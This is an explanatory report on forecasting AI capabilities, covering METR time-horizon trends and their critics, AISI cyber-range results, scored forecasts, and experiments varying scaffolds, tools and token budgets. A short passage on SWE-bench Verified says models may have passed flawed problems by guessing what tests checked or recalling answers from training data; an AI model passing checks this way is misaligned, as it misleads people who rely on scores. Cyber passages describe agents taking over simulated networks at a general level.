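If the starting point is exactly 16 hours, the forecast for April 2027 is between 53 and 178 hours, or from a little over one working week to more than four. Allowing for uncertainty about the starting point widens the range to between 28 and 610 hours, or from under a week to nearly four months of full-time work. Uncertainty about the current model affects the forecast more than the choice of doubling time does, because the high end of the starting interval is more than six times the low end, while the faster rate gives a result only about 3.4 times as large as the slower one.

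In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news outlet The Information and gives a horizon of about one working week for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

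GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026, five months after Mythos Preview. Starting from 16 hours, the slower rate would have given about 26 hours by then and the faster rate about 44. A 40-hour working week fits the faster rate much better, but confirms it only weakly, because METR had changed the tasks and the figure for Mythos Preview was a minimum. Even so, the slower trend predicted poorly. In April 2026, Lee had used a doubling time of six or seven months to predict week-long tasks for some time in 2027.

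Another trend failed even faster. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes on tasks it must answer without first reasoning in writing. Using models from 2019 to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all the tasks, so they could not rule out anything from 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes is above their prediction for 2028.

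### Objections to METR's chart

METR's critics object to the noise in its estimates, its choice of tasks and how tidy those tasks are. METR largely agrees about the noise. METR's note on limitations says "I really have no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The note defends only the slope of the trend, arguing that when horizons range from seconds to hours, even large errors in individual points barely change the doubling time.

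*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, supports him. It allows for uncertainty in human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Doubling times barely change because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same amount shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, it would underestimate how long those tasks take most people. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR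 for the data.

An error of a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every 3.6 months, it shifts the date when models reach a given horizon by a little over four months. This would matter a lot to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a particular job today, but less to someone planning for the next three years.

The choice of tasks has a larger effect. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. The trends were also exponential, but horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models were poor at interpreting what was on the screen. At that ratio, a travel assistant whose model had a four-hour software horizon would have a horizon of about two and a half to six minutes when clicking through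 an airline's website. The ratio has probably changed since, but the travel company still cannot predict what its assistant will manage from a software horizon alone.

Even within software, task length does not always predict difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work. METR's note says its author still does not know why.

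The objection about tidiness is the most serious for predicting real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and software can check the answers. Developers train their models heavily on this kind of task, so models are unusually good at tasks that are easy to test. METR accepts much of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It also says that an eight-hour horizon corresponds to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours, rather than an experienced employee who already knows the project.

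Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. Extrapolating METR's trend gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

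The 26.7 hours in Naam's comparison comes from converting scores on Epoch AI's general capability index into a time horizon, not from a METR measurement. An 80% horizon may also be a harsh standard for real requests, since nobody could fulfil some of them. If a quarter of requests of every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 80%. Naam discusses both problems and still concludes that horizons for real requests are far shorter. He also disputes the slope of the trend, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasts, METR's reply that the slope is sound would be true only of tidy tasks, not of real work.

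Other tests from November 2026 also found a gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the same generation of models can finish a week of well-specified programming but fail at a much shorter job that needs judgement.

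### Cybersecurity trends and jumps

Success in cybersecurity tasks can often be checked automatically, since an attacker either gets into a system or does not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applied METR's method to its own cyber tasks. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the 50% horizon rose from under ten minutes at the start of 2023 to over an hour by the middle of 2025. AISI estimated that it doubled about every eight months and treated this as an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress may have been faster. Experts estimated how long the tasks would take people, rather than timing people doing them.

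Extending that trend from one hour in mid-2025 would give about five hours by December 2026. Results since then suggest that this is much too low. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended practice network. In June, Epoch AI (2026) concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. Anyone who had used the trend to time their defences would have been about seven months late. But Epoch AI found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear. A single trend for "cyber capability" would hide this difference between two closely related skills.

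By December, agents had also taken over AISI's hardest simulated company network (AISI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). The network was well defended, and its builders had not deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so without help in every run they completed, and both carried out original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the two models' cyber abilities.

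The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result therefore does not measure how likely an attack on a real company is to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also show that a score of zero is weak evidence of how the next model will perform.

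A model can go from never taking over a network to always doing so without a sudden change inside the model. Taking over a network requires many steps, and AISI counts a run as a success only if the model completes all of them. As with the 100-step tasks in the theory of long tasks, moderate gains in reliability at each step can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. Testers would have a better chance of seeing the change coming if they recorded how far each failed attempt got. A model that regularly reaches the last step and fails there is much closer to success than one that never gets past the first, although both score zero.

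### A bend in the pretraining curve

Even the trend in pretraining loss, the average error on unseen text, may not be safe to extend, although scaling laws predict this loss well. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* showing how well its successive base models predicted the company's code. METR (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025.

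Standard scaling laws would suggest the opposite. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same fraction of the remaining gap between a model's loss and its lowest possible loss, so each increase lowers loss by less than the one before. To keep loss falling at a steady rate, a developer has to increase computing power faster and faster or find better methods. Making loss fall seven times as fast requires much faster growth in computing power, much better methods, or both.

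This does not refute scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power for a given training method. OpenAI's record tracks loss over time, so it combines the effects of computing power, data and methods, as every trend in this section does. Such a trend can stay straight for years because companies increase spending and find improvements at a fairly regular pace, and it can bend as soon as one of them finds an unusually large improvement. OpenAI's figures cover only its own models and one kind of text, so they cannot show whether other developers' curves bent too. Lower loss also does not directly imply that models can complete longer tasks, because average loss is a poor guide to particular abilities.

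### Using a trend to plan

Planners can use a trend to estimate a range of dates. Suppose a company wants to know when agents will be able to complete a month of work, which METR counts as 167 hours. METR's original trend gave a date of 2030. Starting from Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon in April 2026, agents would reach 167 hours in about April 2027 if horizons double every 105 days, or about March 2028 if they double every 212 days. Using the full interval around the 16-hour estimate widens the range to between September 2026 and October 2028. All these dates are earlier than 2030, so the company has good reason to prepare sooner, even though it can't be confident of the year.

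Developers can also use a trend to decide how often to test. If horizons double every 105 days, a developer that tests once a year could miss an elevenfold increase, while one that tests every three months would miss less than a doubling. The jumps in cybersecurity are a reason to test each new model as well, even if the last test was recent.

High reliability is much harder to project. METR's note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of the tasks. METR does not have such a collection, so a hospital or bank cannot use its chart to predict when an agent will be dependable enough to work unchecked. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other. But both horizons are calculated from the same two-parameter curve, so their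 agreement is weak evidence about the 99% horizon.

The trend also provides little evidence about the other two known unknowns, new tools and groups of agents, because METR chooses one scaffold for each model and tests how well the resulting agent completes set tasks. A horizon also does not measure propensity, so the travel company could not use it to predict what its assistant will do when a website blocks it.

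Very long time horizons are hard to interpret. Most jobs that take people months involve other people, but METR's tasks include no ongoing interaction with a person. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project without feedback. METR's note concludes that there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks distinguishes between the two.

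## Forecasts of AI capability compared with what happened

People can judge the accuracy of an extrapolated trend only later. Many AI forecasts gave dates that have now passed, so people can check which forecasts were wrong, in which direction and by how much.

### A forecast made from release dates

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted how the best agents would score in January 2026 on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bugs in Python software, and an agent succeeds on a bug if its fix passes tests it has not seen. Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions. METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code and 1 is a human expert's result.

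The forecast goes from release date to rating to benchmark score. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The site converts these choices into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time, and then an S-shaped curve from rating to score:

rating = *c* × date + *d*

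score = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* × rating + *b*))

Suppose a model rated 1,300 solves half the tasks and one rated 1,400 solves 73%. On this curve, a model rated 1,500 would solve 88% and one rated 1,600 would solve 95%. Equal gains in rating therefore add less and less to the score as it approaches 100%.

They chose this method after comparing six on past data. They divided 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next one. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points for the chosen method, 12.5 for predicting scores directly from dates, and 19.7 for predicting ratings from computing power instead of dates. Replacing the rating with a general score calculated from many benchmarks reduced the error to 8.2 points, but not every leading model had the necessary results.

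"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" made separate forecasts for agents with a simple scaffold and for the best agents available. The difference between them was already large, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the paper's simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the 421 people who forecast the same benchmarks in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress.

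| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, simple scaffold | Pimpale and colleagues, best agents | Median human forecast | Best result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula and the human forecasters made nearly the same errors on the first two benchmarks. Both sets of forecasts were slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified and far too low on Cybench. Some forecasters had guessed that developers would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. That guess cannot fully explain the low Cybench forecasts, because the formula did not include developers' motives and its forecast was still 16 points too low.

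On RE-Bench, the survey respondents' forecast was almost exactly right and the formula's was much too low, although the result of 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems. The formula relied on tests in which METR had made little effort to elicit the models' best performance, and almost all its data came from models that predated reasoning models. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the work, says that some of the team already thought the forecasts were too low. Survey respondents could allow for reasoning models, and some of those who gave higher forecasts did.

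Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when the best agents would reach 90%. Their central date for SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. In February 2026 this looked too early, because Claude Opus 4.6 had scored only 80.8%. In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to *Claude Mythos system card preview*, a LessWrong discussion. The central date was about a month early, but scores jumped instead of following the forecast's smooth curve.

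The central forecast date for agents passing 90% on Cybench was December 2026, and the interval began in April 2026. The newsletter *Agentic AI* reports that Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in Anthropic's version of the test on every attempt that April. Agents had therefore passed 90% at least eight months before the central date, at or before the start of the interval.

The near miss on SWE-bench Verified deserves less credit than it seems to, because the benchmark was faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark), such as tests that require a function name the task never mentions. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below the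 forecast of 87%.

Yet Mythos Preview scored well above 84%, so it must have passed at least 50 or so of the flawed problems. It may have guessed what the tests checked for, or its training data may have included the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some problems. So forecasters can predict a score correctly and still learn little about the ability it was supposed to measure.

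### Who underestimated AI

Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected unusually fast AI progress, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They still badly underestimated the combined annualised revenue (revenue over a year at the current rate) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of a better one of $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8 times.

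The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasts from the previous 18 months were too low. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that when they predicted a development within six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months.

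Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that model scores on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that software can check, would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July.

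The largest error was in original mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He also misread low scores. Near the bottom of an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will soon make forecasts that are far too low.

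The faster trend affected many benchmarks at once, so ten forecasts that were too low may all reflect the same mistake. They show that forecasters missed a particular acceleration, but they are weaker evidence that forecasters will always underestimate progress.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. By July 2026 they put the figure nearer 75%. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, however. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about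 $65 billion.

### Distant dates for a broad milestone

Forecasts of general ability have stayed much more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from April and May of that year. To qualify as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

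The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. These dates are often quoted without the condition. Multiplying the 80% chance by the 50% chance implied by the median date gives a rough overall chance of 40% by 2050.

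The same panel also forecast the best model's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Most of the growth the panel had expected over eight months appeared within three weeks.

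The panel has not shown that it can forecast even the next few months of software work, so its record gives little reason to trust its 2050 date for a milestone that covers every occupation. The date could still be right, because a single occupation where AI lags would delay the milestone, however quickly AI improves at the others, and most of the panel must also agree that the milestone has been reached.

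In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI would probably become a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. This is roughly the level at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. This forecast and the panel's could both be right, because the panel's definition covers every desk job, not only AI research.

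### Mathematics problems and freelance jobs

Two benchmarks show how unevenly AI abilities have grown. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. The news outlet QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version that September, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning the problems are now too easy for scores to separate the best models.

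The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

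GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all of the hardest mathematics problems in one test, but by Anthropic's figures it succeeded on about 21% of the freelance projects in another.

Progress on freelance work has still been fast. The odds of success (successes per failure) rose about 27-fold in those 13 months, compared with about 770-fold in 14 months on Tier 4. Another 27-fold rise would bring agents' success rate on freelance projects to about 95%. Two data points are too few to support that as a forecast, but the rise so far is a reason not to treat 41% as a sign of a lasting limit.

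### Calibration and unasked questions

Scoring a numerical forecast shows the direction and size of its error. Scoring probability forecasts can also test their calibration. For example, about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

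Forecasters in the AI Digest survey estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers during 2025. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the Brier score of the median estimates is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

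Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's calibration. Todd gave ranges for five of his forecasts, and two results fell outside them. If he meant each range to have an 80% chance of containing the result, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss two or more about a quarter of the time, even if the five questions were unrelated.

Some forecasting questions never get a clear answer. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of dangers in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecasts about it. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she says she first thought the prediction had clearly failed, then found the case more ambiguous.

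A more basic limit is that forecasters answer only the questions someone thought to ask. Five of the 11 questions in the AI Digest survey were about benchmarks, which are convenient because they produce a number on a known date. None was about what a group of agents can do that its members cannot. This is one of the three known unknowns, and even a perfect score on the survey would not show that forecasters can predict it. No survey can test forecasts of unknown unknowns, because no one knows to ask about them.

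Better forecasters will not remove this limit. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear how far their skill extends to other kinds of question, including conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. The travel company needs a conditional forecast of what its assistant will do if given a payment card. If the company decides against the card, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

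### When a wrong date is good enough

Planners can argue that they need only a range wide enough to contain the right date. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she considered this forecast much too conservative. The later estimate for the best models, about one working week, is at the top of her range. A company that had prepared for 40 hours would have been roughly ready, unlike one that had prepared only for 24.

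A wide forecast range helps only if it extends far enough in the direction of the error. Pimpale and colleagues' interval for Cybench allowed for agents arriving up to 28 months later than the central date but only 8 months earlier. Their interval for matching human experts on RE-Bench allowed for 77 months later and 16 months earlier. In both cases the agents arrived earlier than the central date. Anyone who must have defences in place before a capability arrives should plan around the early end of such an interval and consider whether the capability could arrive even sooner.

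A range can also be too wide to help. The RE-Bench interval contained the result, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033. That range might be enough for the travel company, which can cancel its assistant's payment card in a minute if the agent is more capable than expected. It would be of little use to a bank deciding when to replace software that takes three years to rebuild, because the bank would have to start at once or risk finishing years too late.

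## Controlled experiments that change an agent's tools, scaffold or computing budget

Trends and forecasts compare successive models, but researchers can also keep the model the same and change only its tools, its scaffold, its token limit or its number of attempts. If the agent then does better on the same tasks, that change is the likely cause, because the model has not changed.

The travel company could run its assistant on 200 test trips with only a browser, then on the same trips with direct access to airlines' booking systems as well. Suppose it books 60% of the trips correctly with the browser alone and 75% with both. The model can then manage at least 75% on trips like these, but another tool, a better prompt or an extra hour might raise the figure. A test result is therefore a lower bound on capability under stated conditions. If a third set-up scored 50%, the bound would stay at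 75%, because anyone with the model could go back to the second set-up.

Errors in the test carry over to the bound. With 200 trips, a measured score of 75% could be about six points too high or too low by chance alone. A score can also be too high because the model saw the answers in training or exploited a flaw in the scoring. The bound applies only to trips similar to those tested, so it offers no guarantee for harder requests.

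### Hide-and-seek, calculators and browsers

People can know every tool an agent has and still not foresee how the agent will use them. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The agents were not language models and learned only by trial and error. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and lost a point if any of them could be seen. The seekers' scoring was the reverse. Neither team earned points for touching the objects.

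After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them. The researchers expected this to be the last new strategy, but by 380 million games the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then riding the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents move themselves even when they were off the ground, and a box they were gripping moved with them. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

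Nobody added a tool between the 110 millionth and 380 millionth games. The agents were still learning, so this was not a test of a fixed model, but it shows why knowing which tools an agent has is not enough to know what it can do with them. Anyone who stopped watching at 300 million games would have missed the box-riding. Fewer strategies appeared when Baker and colleagues varied the layout less from game to game.

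In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain, a common unit for comparing the value of the tools that language models use. If a model trained with computing power *C* does as well with a tool as a model trained with computing power *C*′ does without it, the tool's gain is *C*′/*C*.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of arithmetic, facts and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the tools helped Toolformer at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Teaching the model to use them took about 0.1% as much computing power as its original training. For WebGPT, which answered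 questions using a web browser, the gain was equivalent to at least a 13-fold increase in training compute. An agent scaffold gave a gain equivalent to at least a 10-fold increase on a programming test, but made the model about 80 times as expensive to run.

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' results, not their own experiments, so they had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also mostly specific to one kind of task. A calculator can improve a model's arithmetic as much as a twentyfold increase in training would, without improving its translation at all. In later experiments, the effect of a tool or scaffold also depended heavily on the model and was sometimes negative.

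### One model in several scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The simplest, ReAct, is the basic agent loop. The second splits planning, acting and reviewing progress into three separate roles. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before it uses any tools. Each model tried each question three times in each scaffold.

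On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold. These figures leave out runs that a software fault spoiled, most of which used the two more structured scaffolds. If the spoiled runs count as failures, the difference between Opus's best and worst scaffolds falls from 28 points to 14. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the three Claude models, this was true on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. Forecasters therefore can't assume that scaffolds will matter less as models improve.

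However, the 28 points combine the effects of scaffold and tools, because the ReAct agents had a full web browser and no text editor, while the others had a search tool and an editor. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus gained about equally from both, so the tools may explain part of its improvement over ReAct. But the difference in tools cannot fully explain why Haiku did clearly worse on the easier questions when it had to plan everything first.

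Other comparisons have found even larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Changing the scaffold can also change which model ranks first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared rankings of the same models on the same tasks under different scaffolds. Agreement between the rankings was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, but only 0.15 on a test of using websites, although the second estimate is very uncertain. Booking travel is more like using websites, so the travel company should be wary of choosing a model from a ranking made with a scaffold other than its own.

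The best scaffold for a model can depend on the task. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), it changed from one set of tasks to another for four of five models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, did no better than METR's own scaffolds for measuring Opus 4.5's time horizon. On CORE-Bench, however, the same model did so much better with Claude Code than with the organisers' scaffold that they declared the benchmark solved about a week after publishing a lower score. Part of the rise came from grading errors that the organisers had corrected, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

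### Tools that make results worse

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested whether models can edit documents without damaging them. The test used real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and sheet music. The model made a change and then had to reverse it, for example by splitting a ledger into one file per type of expense and then merging the files again. A perfect editor would end up with the original document. After ten such round trips, software compared the final version with the original.

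Four OpenAI models did this with and without tools for reading and writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by about 6 points on average. GPT-5.4, the best of them, preserved 71.5% of the content without tools and 68.3% with them.

Laban and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models did worse with tools. The models had to read two to five times as much text when they used tools, and models often do worse with long inputs. The tasks also required understanding the document, so a short program could not do them. The scaffold was basic, and a better one might reverse the result. GPT-5.4's performance fell less than that of the other models, and it used code more than the older GPT-4.1 did.

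A long list of tools can itself make a model less accurate, because the model has to read the list and choose from it. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reviews several studies in which accuracy fell as the list grew, including one that varied its length from 1 tool to 11,100. The effect seems to depend on the model. In *InData* (2025), models analysed data either with 100 tools or with only the ones they needed. Small models did better with the short list, and large models did better with the long one.

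Adding scaffold components can also lower performance. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), a small 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.233 on question answering with tools alone, but 0.177 with tools and all the other components the researchers tried.

These failures affect what users get, but they do not reduce what the models can do, since anyone can remove the tools. If the travel company connects 50 tools and the assistant becomes worse at choosing flights, its customers get the worse assistant, even if the model could do better in another set-up.

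### Larger token budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent can use on a task, because tokens cost money. The limit rarely mattered much until late 2025, because most models got stuck long before reaching it. AISI and a security firm, Irregular, raised the limits on their private hacking tests, and AISI reported the results in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain cost about twice as much as the one before. An average attempt with the larger budget still cost only about $10.

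The effect is starker in a single long attack. The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a limit of 10 million would have recorded a failure every time. Raising the budget also takes no special skill. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

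The token budget also affects measured trends. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, as AISI had earlier estimated, they would double about every 2.9 months at the larger one. AISI kept the smaller budget for measuring horizons because, without that limit, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

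Extra tokens help more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models the same simple scaffold and far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The last column below shows the average gain per doubling of the token budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
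|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

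Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little overall, for different reasons. On TerminalBench, each doubling of the budget helped almost as much as in mathematics, but the usual budget was already close to the larger one. On SWE-Bench Pro, extra tokens helped little. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the experiment used only 12 of its problems.

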